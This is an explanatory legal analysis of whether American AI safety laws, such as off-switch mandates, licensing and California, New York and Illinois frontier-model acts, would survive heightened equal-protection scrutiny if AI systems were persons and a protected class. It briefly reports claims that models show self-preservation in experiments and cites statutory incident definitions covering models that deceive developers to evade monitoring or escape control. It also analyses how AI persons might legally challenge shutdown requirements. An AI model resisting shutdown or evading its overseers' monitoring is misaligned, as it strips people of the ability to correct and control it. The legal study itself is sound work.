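# Could AI safety laws survive strict or intermediate scrutiny if AI were a protected class?

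## What is being assumed, and what do the two tests require?

AI safety laws are meant to keep AI systems from doing serious harm. A licensing law forbids developers from training, releasing or running a system without official approval. A shutdown mandate requires that people be able to switch a system off, or orders them to do so under stated conditions. A capability restriction forbids building, keeping or using particular abilities. American legislatures have fairly broad freedom to pass such laws, partly because an AI system is legally a thing and has no rights that a law could violate.

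Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who shared the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, said that advanced AI models already show signs of self-preservation in experiments, and warned that "eventually giving them rights would mean we're not allowed to shut them down" (The Hans India, *AI Rights Debate*). AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026), a commentary on state legislation, adds that a very capable system might use the right to own property and make contracts to gather wealth or political power at everyone else's expense.

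Under American law, having rights would not by itself protect an AI from being switched off, although Bengio reasons as if it would. Human beings have rights, and governments still quarantine, imprison, license and disarm them. A right changes how good the government's reason must be and how closely the rule must match that reason. Courts judge both using tests that differ greatly in strictness, so whether an AI safety law survived would depend on which test applied and how lawmakers had written the law.

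### Two assumptions, neither of them law

The question requires two assumptions that are easy to confuse. The first, personhood, is that some AI systems ("AI persons") are persons under the Fourteenth Amendment to the Constitution and have constitutional rights of their own. The second, protected status, is that a law singling out AI persons must pass strict or intermediate scrutiny ("heightened scrutiny"), as laws that classify people by race or sex must.

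Under equal protection law, personhood without protected status would change much less than Bengio fears. The Congressional Research Service's *West Virginia v. B.P.J.* (2026) explains that most classifications, including those by income and disability, get only the lenient default test. Poor people and disabled people are persons, yet a law that treats them differently usually survives if it has a reasonable link to a legitimate purpose. AI persons without protected status would likewise rarely win on equal protection, though they could still invoke other rights, such as fair procedure before the state takes a person's life or liberty.

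Neither assumption describes current law. According to AI Frontiers, AI systems are not legal persons with rights and duties of their own. *Legal Personhood of Potential People* (Kalantry, 2025) states that "no court has yet granted AI personhood". Protected status is even further off. In *West Virginia v. B. P. J.* (2026), a case about school sports, the U.S. Supreme Court again declined to settle whether laws that classify by transgender status get heightened scrutiny, an issue that divides federal appeals courts. Although this is only one decision, it seems fairly safe to infer that a Court unwilling to settle that question for a group of people is unlikely to extend heightened scrutiny to software soon.

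### The clause and the three tests

The Equal Protection Clause, which dates from 1868, forbids a state to deny "to any person within its jurisdiction the equal protection of the laws". Nearly every law treats some groups differently from others, such as adults and children or drivers and pedestrians, so the U.S. Supreme Court does not apply the clause literally. It reads the clause alongside "the practical necessity that most legislation classifies for one purpose or another". A state needs little justification for most distinctions between groups, but a great deal for a few kinds.

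The Equal Protection Clause applies only to the states. But the Fifth Amendment forbids the federal government to take life, liberty or property without due process of law, and the Supreme Court reads this as guaranteeing equal protection too. Courts therefore apply essentially the same tests to federal laws, so Congress could not avoid them by passing an AI licensing law itself.

The tests differ in who has to persuade the court, what sort of interest the law must serve, and how closely the law must fit that interest.

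| Test | Typical trigger | Who bears the burden | Interest | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational-basis review | Income, disability, age and most other lines | The challenger | Legitimate | Reasonably related |
| Intermediate scrutiny | Sex | The government | Important | Substantially related |
| Strict scrutiny | Race, colour, national origin | The government | Compelling | Narrowly tailored, with no workable alternative that burdens the group less |

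The burden of proof decides who loses when the evidence is unclear, as it usually is for a technology whose worst harms have not happened. Under rational-basis review, the challenger has to rule out every conceivable legitimate reason for the law. Legislators need not have gathered any evidence, and the state's lawyers may think of the reason afterwards. Under strict or intermediate scrutiny, the government has to justify the law by the purpose lawmakers actually had. For a sex classification, the Congressional Research Service describes the required showing as an "exceedingly persuasive justification".

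To illustrate the tests with an example that doesn't involve AI, suppose a state bars one group of drivers from the roads between midnight and 5 a.m. to reduce fatal crashes at night.

If the group is drivers over seventy-five, the law gets rational-basis review and almost certainly stands. The state does not need crash figures, and its lawyers only have to suggest that night vision weakens with age. The state does not have to exempt an eighty-year-old with perfect eyesight, and it does not matter that drunk thirty-year-olds may kill more people.

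Suppose instead that the law bars men. Now the state has to bring evidence. Say its figures show that men cause three fatal night crashes for every one that women cause, but that only one man in two thousand ever causes one. The law would probably fail, even though preventing deaths is plainly an important interest and the difference between the sexes is real. In its sports decision, the U.S. Supreme Court said that a classification may fit too loosely if the state's interests "do not apply to an especially large subclass" of the people it covers, and here they do not apply to 1,999 men in every two thousand. The majority also distinguished sport from ordinary jobs and schooling, where the government must often treat people without regard to sex, and driving seems closer to a job than to a sport.

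Finally, suppose the law bars people whose families come from a particular country. Strict scrutiny applies. A court might well accept that saving lives is a compelling interest, but that alone would not save the law, which must also be narrowly tailored. The state could test night vision, lower the speed limit or put more police on the roads after midnight, and each of these would reduce dangerous driving whatever the driver's origin. If such measures would work about as well, the ban is not narrowly tailored.

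The state wants to prevent the same deaths in every version. The versions differ in who has to prove what, and in how many harmless drivers the law may cover.

### The line, or the group?

Courts often ask whether a law draws a certain kind of line, such as one based on sex. The common term "protected class" can obscure this by suggesting that the Constitution protects only certain vulnerable groups. When the line appears in the text of the law, lawyers call it a facial classification. It can matter little which side of the line the law disadvantages. In the sports case, West Virginia and Idaho kept what the Court calls biological males off girls' and women's teams to preserve opportunities for girls and women. The U.S. Supreme Court applied intermediate scrutiny because the laws sorted students by sex, even though men are not a group that American law has historically held down.

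The same reasoning would apply to laws that favour AI persons. A statute might, for example, reserve some public computing capacity for them or excuse them from a fee that human applicants must pay. If the distinction between artificial and human persons were suspect in the way that race and sex are, a human who lost out could sue, and the government would have to justify the favour under the same test that applies to a burden.

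Judges still talk about groups, though. In the sports case, Justice Thomas wrote separately that transgender status "is not a suspect class", while Justice Sotomayor, according to the Congressional Research Service, regards transgender people as a class that merits intermediate scrutiny in its own right. Judges tend to consider the group, as both justices did, when deciding whether a new kind of classification should trigger heightened scrutiny. Once it does, they tend to examine the classification itself. This report assumes protected status, so it starts at the second stage.

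### What changed in 2025 and 2026

The wording of the tests has not changed. In 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court took its statement of intermediate scrutiny from its 2025 decision in *United States v. Skrmetti*, which carried forward language from older sex-discrimination cases. The Congressional Research Service's July 2026 summary also states strict scrutiny in the familiar terms.

The sports case did make intermediate scrutiny easier for a law to survive. The plaintiffs accepted that states may keep most biological males off girls' teams, but they asked for an exception for transgender athletes who had taken puberty blockers or hormones, arguing that the safety and fairness reasons did not apply to them. Six justices refused. The majority held that the state need not compare individuals or grant exemptions as long as the line it draws fits its interest well enough in general. A footnote adds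 that courts do not entertain "as-applied" challenges under intermediate scrutiny or rational-basis review. (An as-applied challenge argues that a generally valid law is invalid as applied to the challenger.) The majority called the plaintiffs' request "a backdoor argument for strict scrutiny", which demands a "much tighter relationship" between the line and the interest.

An AI person with an excellent safety record probably could not use that record to win a personal exemption under intermediate scrutiny, but it would have a much better argument under strict scrutiny.

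The opinion also makes the burden of proof less clear. Formally, the states had to justify their laws. But on the disputed science, the majority stressed that the record "does not definitively establish" that the states were wrong, which comes close to asking the plaintiffs to prove their case. This was a fallback argument, since the majority had already said that the plaintiffs' medical claim would not change the result even if it were true. The majority also added that "judicial deference does not mean abdication". Still, a government lawyer defending an AI safety law under intermediate scrutiny would quote the passage about the record. Three justices disagreed with this half of the decision. According to the Congressional Research Service, they would have let the trial court resolve the factual questions about transgender girls' physical abilities before any ruling on the merits.

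The opinion does not relax strict scrutiny, so the two tests differ more in practice than the words "important" and "compelling" suggest.

### Natural and corporate persons

American law already recognises persons who are not human. A corporation can own property, sign contracts and be sued for harm, and the Supreme Court has counted corporations as persons under the Equal Protection Clause since the nineteenth century. AI systems could in principle satisfy the assumption of personhood in the same way, but this would make little difference to safety laws.

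Kalantry relies on a theory by the legal scholar Jessica Berg, who separates natural persons, who are living human beings, from juridical persons. An entity can become a juridical person because it has morally relevant interests, such as an interest in not suffering, or because its personhood is useful to natural persons and to society. Corporations qualify because they are useful. They let people pool capital and limit their losses, and they give injured customers someone to sue. On Berg's account, the law may limit a juridical person's rights as far as the interests of natural persons and society require. American law is consistent with this account. States charter corporations, require banks to obtain licences and dissolve companies that break the rules, and courts ordinarily apply rational-basis review to laws that treat corporations differently from individuals. An AI system with only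 corporate personhood would be in roughly the same legal position as a bank, which the government can close without violating equal protection.

A natural person, by contrast, has rights for their own sake. Berg reserves this category for human beings, but AI Frontiers raises the possibility of "natural personhood with fundamental rights similar to those of humans". If an AI system had such rights, deletion (destroying its weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, along with its stored state) would begin to resemble killing. Suspension, which stops the system but keeps the weights and state, would resemble detention. A statute that sorts persons by whether they are artificial would resemble one that sorts them by birth. The government could no longer argue that the law created this person for its own convenience and may therefore abolish it. Theorists still dispute how the two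 kinds of personhood relate, and corporations have some constitutional rights that courts enforce vigorously, including free speech. But heightened scrutiny is a serious prospect only for an AI person with rights of the natural kind.

### The states that have said no

State legislatures have been moving the other way. Idaho was first, in 2022, with a statute, reproduced in *Idaho Legislation*, that denies personhood to AI, animals, lifeless objects and parts of the natural environment. North Dakota followed in 2023. Utah's ban took effect on 1 May 2024. The Utah Code's *Legal personhood restricted* (2024) bars governmental entities from granting or recognising legal personhood in artificial intelligence or in ten other categories, including weather and astronomical objects. Tennessee became the fourth state in April 2026, according to the legislative tracker FastDemocracy, with an act that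 excludes artificial intelligence, software and any type of machine from the meaning of "person" in the state's code.

These legislatures took care to preserve the legal personhood of corporations. Idaho's statute has a clause that preserves the status of existing kinds of legal entity, and *Tennessee Senate Bill SB0837* (2025), as first filed, lists corporations, firms, companies and associations as persons in the line above the exclusion of AI.

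More bills are pending. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio*, a summary of a survey of this legislation, counts twelve states where lawmakers have introduced bills of this type since 2022. Oklahoma's House passed one by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit*, but LegiList's *HB 3546* records no action after 21 April. An Ohio bill would also declare that AI systems are not conscious, but in November *Ohio likely won't pass AI regulations before year ends* (Trau, 2026) described the state as unlikely to enact any AI regulation before the legislature's December deadline. The newest proposal comes from Kentucky. In September, *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* (James, 2026) reported that Representative Adrielle Camuel plans a bill that would also stop defendants from using AI to avoid criminal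 liability.

None of this would defeat the assumption of personhood if a federal court accepted it. The meaning of "person" in the Fourteenth Amendment is a question of federal law, and Article VI makes the Constitution supreme over state law and binds state judges to it. The country adopted the amendment after the Civil War largely to protect formerly enslaved people from hostile state legislatures. The amendment could not have protected them if those legislatures could decide who counted as a person.

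The statutes mostly do not attempt that much anyway. The definitions in the Utah Code (2024) limit "legal personhood" to rights and obligations "under the laws of this state", and Tennessee's act governs the word only as the Tennessee Code uses it. In practice, the statutes affect state judges, who might otherwise recognise AI persons case by case under the common law. Even that effect is disputed in Utah, where the Nonhuman Rights Project's *Complaint for Declaratory Relief* (2025) challenges the statute as vague and unconstitutional on its face. The Regulatory Review describes the suit as a pending separation-of-powers challenge.

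If both assumptions became law, these four statutes would be challenged early. Each draws a facial classification, and Idaho's and Utah's use it to deny AI every right that state law gives to persons. A state would find such a denial much harder to defend than a rule about when an AI system must have an off switch.

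## Which AI safety laws would face heightened scrutiny at all?

Even if AI persons were a protected class, most AI safety laws that states have passed so far would probably get rational-basis review. Heightened scrutiny applies to laws that explicitly classify by membership in a protected class, and to neutrally worded laws that lawmakers pass in order to treat that class differently. The main state laws on advanced AI mostly distinguish between companies, based on their revenue and how much computing power they use.

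### Three laws that bind developers

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) all regulate "frontier models", which are general-purpose AI models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The three acts share most of their definitions and core duties (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

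Each act binds the "frontier developer", the person who trains such a model. Most duties apply only to developers that, with their affiliates, earned more than $500 million in the previous year. The law firm Akerman estimates that perhaps a dozen companies meet this threshold.

These large developers must publish and follow a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The model must also have given expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded the control of its developer or user. Developers must also publish a report with each new model and tell the state about critical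 safety incidents, which include a model deceiving its developer to get round monitoring in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Filing required to operate | No | Yes, renewed every two years | Yes, renewed every year |
| Independent audit | No | No | Yearly, from 2028 |
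| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Status in December 2026 | In force since January | In force from 1 January 2027 | Filing from 1 January 2027, frameworks from 2028 |

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). Registration opened on 10 November (Chip Dispatch, *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal*, 2026), and a week later the attorney general announced a unit to enforce the act (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026). Illinois's governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

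None of the three acts requires anyone to switch off a model or remove one of its abilities. The closest thing to licensing is the filing rule in New York and Illinois, which bars a large developer from developing or operating a frontier model without a current disclosure statement. But the statement mostly covers owners, addresses and contacts, and the rule sets no safety standard for the model.

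A company that earns $600 million has duties that a company earning $400 million does not. This is an ordinary economic distinction, and California's stated wish to avoid burdening smaller companies would easily justify it. An AI person might itself be a developer under the New York and Illinois laws, whose definitions of "person" begin with "an individual". If it counted as an individual and trained a large enough successor, it would have the same duties as a human who did so. Akerman unsurprisingly did not include equal protection among the three most likely constitutional challenges to SB 315.

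A law that binds only companies may still face heightened scrutiny. If a state required landlords to report any suspicious behaviour by tenants born in one particular country, the law would bind only landlords, but it would plainly classify tenants, and the tenants could challenge it. An AI person could make a similar argument against the duty to report models that deceive their developers, since no act requires employers to report deceptive humans.

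The state could reasonably argue that most of these provisions take nothing from the AI person. Publishing a model's supported languages or a company's risk policy does not restrict the model. Incident-reporting requirements are more open to challenge, because a report could lead officials to act against a particular system. The state could still say that the report concerns the developer's safety controls, much as a hospital's infection report concerns the hospital.

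The most plausible way to bring the existing acts under heightened scrutiny is to challenge the duty they place on developers to follow their own frameworks. The Fourteenth Amendment restricts states, not private companies, so a developer that switches off an AI person by its own choice does not violate the Equal Protection Clause. But if the developer has committed in its framework to shutting down a model that passes some danger threshold, the state can fine the developer for failing to do it. An AI person could argue that the fine is state action. In *Shelley v. Kraemer* (1948), the Supreme Court held that state courts could not enforce private agreements against selling homes to Black buyers, because enforcement was itself state action. The argument would probably be difficult to win, since courts have rarely extended *Shelley* beyond its facts.

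### Unequal effects

A law can burden one group far more than another without classifying by group. In *Washington v. Davis* (1976), Black applicants to the Washington, D.C. police challenged a verbal skills test that they failed at about four times the rate of white applicants. The Supreme Court held that the unequal failure rate did not by itself trigger strict scrutiny and that the challengers had to show a discriminatory purpose. The Court worried that a rule based on effects alone would threaten a whole range of "tax, welfare, public service, regulatory, and licensing statutes", since almost all of them burden some groups more than others.

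*Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts v. Feeney* (1979) defines discriminatory purpose. Massachusetts gave veterans an absolute preference for many civil service jobs. More than 98% of the state's veterans were men, so the preference shut women out of most of the best posts, and legislators knew it. The Court upheld the law, holding that a discriminatory purpose requires lawmakers to have chosen the policy at least in part "because of", and not merely "in spite of", its adverse effects on the group. The law also disadvantaged many men who had never served, which made it hard to see as a disguised preference for men.

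*Davis* and *Feeney* would protect many safety laws from heightened scrutiny. If a state limited how much electricity any data centre could draw at peak hours, AI persons would bear nearly all of the burden, but as a side effect of preventing blackouts. Courts would apply rational-basis review to the law.

It's less clear that *Feeney* would protect a law meant to restrain AI systems. Massachusetts wanted to reward veterans, and its law would have served that purpose equally well if half of them had been women. A legislature that requires off-switches wants AI systems to be easier to stop, so the law achieves its purpose by burdening AI persons. The state would reply that it acted because of the danger and would have imposed the same rule on anything equally dangerous. But under *Feeney*, a challenger must show only that lawmakers wanted the adverse effect, even if they didn't dislike the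 group. An AI person would therefore have a better argument about purpose than Helen Feeney had.

The legislatures that passed SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 thought of AI systems as products. It would be odd to find that they meant to disadvantage a group of persons they did not believe existed. But *Feeney* covers a legislature that "selected or reaffirmed" a policy, so a state that re-enacted or tightened its law after courts recognised AI persons could not rely on this defence.

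### How *Skrmetti* read a law

The Supreme Court's most important recent decision on whether a law classifies at all is *United States v. Skrmetti* (2025). Tennessee had barred doctors from giving minors puberty blockers or hormones to treat gender dysphoria (distress at a mismatch between a person's sex and gender identity). Doctors could still give minors the same drugs for other conditions, such as early puberty. The challengers argued that the law classified by sex because a boy could take testosterone to develop as a typical boy does, but a girl could not take it for the same purpose.

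Six justices disagreed. They held that the law distinguished minors from adults and some medical uses from others, and that neither distinction triggers heightened scrutiny. Mentioning sex was not enough to trigger it either, because the law barred minors of both sexes from getting the drugs for the forbidden uses.

The majority also rejected the argument that the law classified by transgender status. It reasoned that the law divided minors into those who wanted the drugs for forbidden uses, all of whom were transgender, and those who wanted them for permitted uses, who included both transgender and other minors. The Court took this reasoning from *Geduldig v. Aiello* (1974), which held that excluding pregnancy from a state disability insurance programme did not classify by sex. Only women can become pregnant, but the people who are not pregnant include both sexes. Both decisions left an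 exception for laws that use such a distinction as a pretext for discrimination.

This reasoning would be very useful to a state defending a safety law. Everything trained with more than 10²⁶ operations is an AI system, but the group below the threshold includes both human beings and smaller AI systems. The state would argue, following *Skrmetti*, that the law classifies by computing power.

This argument is stronger for some wordings than for others. The existing acts define a frontier model as a kind of "artificial intelligence model", so they cover a model only if it is AI. A law that applied only to women over six feet tall would still be a sex classification, even though most women would be exempt. By the same reasoning, a restriction on "AI systems above 10²⁶ operations" looks like a facial classification with a size threshold added. The existing acts can survive this objection because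 they mostly impose paperwork on developers, but a law that used the same definition to restrict the models themselves would be harder to defend.

### When a neutral criterion is a proxy

Lawmakers could respond by never mentioning AI, for example by requiring a licence for "any entity able to copy itself onto another computer". The wording is neutral, but no human can copy itself this way, so an AI person would argue that the ability is a proxy for the protected class.

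That objection has good support. In *Bray v. Alexandria Women's Health Clinic* (1993), a case about a civil rights statute, the Supreme Court said that "a tax on wearing yarmulkes is a tax on Jews". Under *Feeney*, if no neutral ground plausibly explains a law's effect, the effect itself shows that the law was never neutral. Applying a neutrally worded law unequally can also violate equal protection, as the Court held in *Yick Wo v. Hopkins* (1886). A San Francisco ordinance required official consent to run a laundry in a wooden building, and officials refused about 200 Chinese applicants while letting some 80 non-Chinese applicants carry on.

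*Geduldig* and *Skrmetti* point the other way. In both cases, only members of one group could have the regulated characteristic, yet the laws got rational-basis review. The best way to reconcile the cases is probably to ask why lawmakers would care about the characteristic. Lawmakers have no sensible reason to tax yarmulkes except that Jews wear them, but they have an obvious reason to care about self-copying, since a dangerous system that can copy itself is hard to recall.

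Another useful question is whether the rule would exempt an AI person who lacks the regulated ability. Suppose there are 1,000 AI persons and 80 of them can copy themselves. A licence requirement for self-copying would not affect the other 920. A licence requirement for "any entity whose reasoning runs on computer chips" would cover all 1,000 and no humans, so the phrase is another way of saying "AI". Courts would very likely treat it as a facial classification, or at least infer the forbidden purpose from it.

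The strongest neutral criterion is one that some humans also meet. If the licence covers any entity able to design a new pathogen without help, it applies to some human biologists as well as some AI persons. As in *Feeney*, pretext is harder to infer when more people outside the protected class share the burden. But the state would have to enforce the rule against the biologists too. If it licensed them automatically and made every AI person wait two years, an AI person could rely on *Yick Wo*.

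### Six sample provisions

The forecasts below are inferences from these cases.

| Provision | Likely test | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| Developer disclosure | Rational-basis review | The duty falls on companies and restricts no AI person |
| Third-party audit | Rational-basis review | The auditor checks the company's compliance |
| Licence for "any AI system" | Heightened scrutiny | The text names the class |
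| Licence for any entity with a stated ability | Rational-basis review, unless the ability is a proxy | Whether the ability explains the danger, and who else has it |
| Mandatory off-switch for AI systems | Heightened scrutiny | Only AI persons must be stoppable |
| Ban on AI control of critical infrastructure | Heightened scrutiny | AI persons lose work that humans may do |

Audits could also raise constitutional privacy problems. SB 315 gives auditors access to all materials reasonably necessary for their work, some of which an AI person might regard as its private records. But a privacy claim would not turn a rule about company audits into a classification of persons.

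If a law required a licence to train or run "any AI system", a court might apply heightened scrutiny to the running requirement and rational-basis review to the training requirement, even if both were in the same sentence of the statute. The running requirement determines whether an existing AI person can keep running, whereas humans need no licence to exist. The training requirement applies before there is any AI person to treat unequally. Separating the two would be new law, and a judge might instead review the licence as a whole.

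A state defending an off-switch requirement would argue that humans cannot have off-switches, so there is nobody to compare AI persons with. If the law named "AI systems", that argument would probably not exempt it from heightened scrutiny. The difference between humans and AI persons might well justify the requirement, but the government would have to prove it. The state could avoid that burden by regulating equipment instead. For example, it could require an emergency stop on every industrial robot, whether a human or an AI person controls it.

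The infrastructure ban resembles a law that bars one group from an occupation. A legislature could fairly easily replace it with a neutral law requiring anyone who wants to control a power grid to pass the same reliability test. If AI persons failed the test four times as often as humans, the disparity would match the one in *Davis*, and the test would most likely get rational-basis review. But the test would also allow any AI person that passed to control a grid, which supporters of a ban would want to prevent.

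### Who could sue

An AI person restricted by a law could sue in its own name if it could find a lawyer and show a concrete injury. But the first challenger might well be a company, since companies already bring constitutional cases against AI laws, mostly on grounds other than equal protection, such as free speech. According to Akerman, Elon Musk's company xAI sued over a Colorado AI law with the federal government's support, and Colorado repealed the law before it took effect.

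A company has no protected status of its own, so to get heightened scrutiny it would have to assert the rights of AI persons. Federal courts generally require plaintiffs to assert their own rights, but they make exceptions. In *Powers v. Ohio* (1991), the Supreme Court let a white defendant object to a prosecutor's removal of Black jurors. It looked for an injury to the litigant, a close relationship between the litigant and the person whose rights are at stake, and some obstacle to that person suing. Courts relax these requirements when enforcing a law against the plaintiff would indirectly violate someone else's rights. The classic example is *Craig v. Boren* (1976), in which a beer seller asserted the rights of its customers.

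A developer facing a fine for leaving out an off-switch fits this pattern quite well. The fine injures the developer. The developer made the AI person and runs it, so their relationship is about as close as a commercial relationship can be. The AI person may also face an obstacle, because it cannot easily hire a lawyer if the developer controls its messages and money.

Three limits might still stop the company:

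- **The AI person has to be identifiable.** In *Kowalski v. Tesmer* (2004), the Court refused to let lawyers assert the rights of future clients they had not yet met. A developer could probably sue for a system it already runs, but it would struggle to sue for models it had not trained.
- **The AI person may be able to sue.** The more legal capacity AI persons have, the weaker a company's claim that it must speak for them.
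- **Their interests may conflict.** In *Elk Grove Unified School District v. Newdow* (2004), the Court would not let a father challenge the Pledge of Allegiance in his daughter's school, partly because his interests and hers might conflict.

A developer's interests would often conflict seriously with those of its AI persons. Suppose a developer defeats an off-switch mandate by arguing that the law discriminates against AI persons. The developer avoids the cost of complying, but it can still build an off-switch and use it whenever it likes, because the Equal Protection Clause does not bind private companies. The AI person might gain nothing from the victory. A court that noticed this would have a good reason to refuse the suit, or at least to appoint someone independent to represent the AI person.

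The Supreme Court may also narrow the exceptions. In *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization* (2022), the majority criticized earlier abortion cases for ignoring the ordinary limits on third-party standing. Justice Thomas went further in a 2020 dissent, arguing that nobody can establish standing by asserting another person's constitutional rights. If a majority adopted his view, companies could not use protected status in this way at all.

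Protected status would give companies a new legal argument against safety laws, and any company with standing could use it without the rest of the industry's agreement. According to Akerman, OpenAI and Anthropic supported SB 315, while trade groups such as the Computer and Communications Industry Association and TechNet opposed or criticised it. AI persons could also sue over laws that their own developers had supported.

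## Is preventing an AI catastrophe a compelling interest?

Once a court decides that a safety law singles out AI persons, the government must name the interest the law serves. Under strict scrutiny, that interest must be compelling, and preventing mass death seems an obvious candidate. Judging from past cases, none of which involved AI, a state would probably succeed if it named a specific danger to human life, such as the release of an engineered virus. It would probably have more trouble if it cited "AI catastrophe" in general, and much more if it cited a wish to keep humans in charge for its own sake.

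### Saving lives and national security

Courts have accepted interests far less weighty than human survival as compelling. In *Williams-Yulee v. The Florida Bar* (2015), the U.S. Supreme Court reviewed a Florida rule that stopped candidates for judge from personally asking for campaign money. The Court applied strict scrutiny because the rule restricted speech, but upheld it, holding that preserving public confidence in judges is a compelling interest. Preventing thousands of deaths would presumably qualify too.

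Judges also give national security great weight. After a December 2023 hearing in *Students for Fair Admissions v. The United States Naval Academy*, Richard Bennett, a federal district judge in Maryland, refused to stop the academy from considering applicants' race while the case went on, noting that courts are traditionally reluctant to second-guess the executive on military matters. A year later, after a trial, he ruled that the academy had proved a compelling national security interest in a diverse officer corps (Fortune, 2024).

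That ruling is no longer a precedent. The academy changed its policy after an executive order, and the appeals court dismissed the case as moot in July 2025 (Harrison, 2025, *4th Circ. Dismisses Naval Academy Admissions Appeal*). The BayNet's *Appeals Court Vacates Ruling On Race-Conscious Admissions At the U.S. Naval Academy* reports that a federal judge vacated the ruling. The decision still shows what one judge was willing to accept, but he was deferring to the military. A state legislature defending an AI law could not expect the same deference, though Congress might get some.

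### A very short list

Racial classifications are much harder to justify than restrictions on speech. In *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), the Supreme Court ended race-conscious admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina. It said that its precedents had identified "only two compelling interests" that could justify sorting people by race, and it repeated that passage in *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026). One is remedying specific past discrimination that broke the law. The other is "avoiding imminent and serious risks to human safety in prisons", which comes from *Johnson v. California* (2005), a case about segregating prisoners.

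Preventing an AI catastrophe resembles the interest in prison safety because both involve protecting human lives. But the Court has not recognized preventing an AI catastrophe as a compelling interest, so a state would have to persuade it to do so.

*Callais* shows that the Court will sometimes recognize a new compelling interest. After a federal judge held that Louisiana's congressional map probably violated the Voting Rights Act, the state drew a second district with a Black majority. For over 30 years the Court had assumed, without deciding, that complying with the Act could justify using race in this way. In April 2026, six justices held that it can. They then read the relevant section as imposing liability only where the evidence strongly suggests intentional discrimination, concluded that it had not required the second district, and struck down the new map. Complying with the Act is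 now the third interest on the Court's list, but it is closely related to what came before, because fighting intentional discrimination was more or less on the list already. Adding an interest in preventing future technological disasters would be a much bigger step.

The state could argue that the list of compelling interests is short because those cases involved race, not because strict scrutiny always allows so few. The Court applies the same test in speech cases and accepts more interests. In a 2016 admissions case, it explained its strictness by saying that race "so seldom" provides a relevant basis for treating people differently. Whether a worker is a human or a system that can copy itself matters to safety far more often than anyone's race does. The AI person would answer that a court that gave AI persons strict scrutiny must already have considered that difference and distrusted it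 as a reason for treating them differently. It is unclear who would win, so a careful legislature would try to meet the standard set in the race cases.

### Imminent, serious and measurable

The state would have difficulty showing that an AI catastrophe is "imminent". Prison guards who fear a riot may know which gangs are involved and roughly when they will fight, but nobody can predict when an AI-assisted pandemic would happen. The existing state acts require only that a catastrophic risk be "foreseeable", which is a much weaker standard.

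Still, the word "imminent" seems to describe the prison cases rather than set a rule for every compelling interest. Remedying past discrimination is a compelling interest, for example, even though it involves no imminent risk. The state could also argue that the relevant deadline is its last chance to prevent the harm. If a dangerous system can copy itself onto computers abroad, a law passed days before an attack would come too late. A court would probably accept some version of this argument. How probable the harm must be is a separate question that depends mostly on evidence.

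The seriousness of the harm should be easy to show. The existing acts set their threshold at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries in one incident, and most prison riots kill far fewer people. Their alternative threshold, more than $1 billion of damage, is harder to defend, because a cyberattack that erased bank records could exceed it without hurting anyone, and "human safety" would not cover that. A legislature could address the two kinds of harm in separate provisions, so that one could survive without the other.

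The requirement that an interest be measurable is harder to meet. Anderson (2024) explains in *Race-Conscious Admissions and Equal Protection in Higher Education*, a Congressional Research Service analysis, that Harvard and North Carolina wanted to expose students to diverse viewpoints, train future leaders and foster understanding between races. The Court called these goals worthy but "amorphous", and not "sufficiently measurable" for judges to review, because no judge could tell when a university had achieved them. By contrast, the Court said, judges can assess whether racial violence threatens a prison badly enough to justify separating inmates, and whether a remedy has undone the effects of past segregation.

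Deaths are much easier to count than understanding between races, but the number of deaths from an AI catastrophe is zero before the law and, if all goes well, zero afterwards. If a prison has 40 racially motivated assaults in one year and 10 in the next, after it separates inmates by race, a judge can see both the problem and the improvement. If a state has no AI-assisted pandemics in the ten years before its law and none in the ten years after, a judge can't tell whether the law prevented one or did nothing.

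The state would therefore have to measure something that comes before the harm. It could test how often AI systems complete the steps needed to make a dangerous virus, or count the safety incidents that developers report. The Naval Academy case suggests how a court might treat such measures. The government offered demographic data, the views of senior officers, feedback from service members and the absence of race riots. The plaintiffs replied that the Supreme Court had already rejected surveys as a measure. Judge Bennett of the federal district court in Maryland accepted in his first opinion that a court could at least examine the demographic data. After the trial, he called the interest "indeed measurable", according to Fortune.

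An AI person would attack this reasoning by pointing out that a virus test shows what an AI system can do, but not how many lives a law has saved. Demographic data likewise show whether the officer corps is diverse, but not whether diversity helps win wars. The virus test is still much closer to the harm than anything the universities offered, since a system that can't complete the steps can't help anyone else complete them.

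The state could also cite *Williams-Yulee*, where the Court admitted that public confidence in judges "does not easily reduce to precise definition" and is difficult to document, yet found the interest compelling. Chief Justice Roberts wrote both that opinion and the *Harvard* opinion. They probably differ because he expects more precision when the government sorts people by race. If courts modelled protection for AI persons on protection against racial discrimination, they would presumably expect the same precision.

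### When would the law end?

The Court also faulted Harvard and North Carolina for having no end date for considering race in admissions and no benchmark for deciding when to stop. According to Anderson, *Grutter v. Bollinger* (2003) had allowed race-conscious admissions only as a temporary measure, limited by an expiry date or by periodic reviews of whether it was still necessary. The Court took the lack of an endpoint as further evidence that judges could not review the universities' goals.

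The requirement that racial classifications be temporary fits AI safety laws badly. The *Grutter* Court expected racial preferences to be unnecessary in 25 years. The danger from AI may grow as systems become more capable, so a legislature could not honestly promise that a safety law would become unnecessary.

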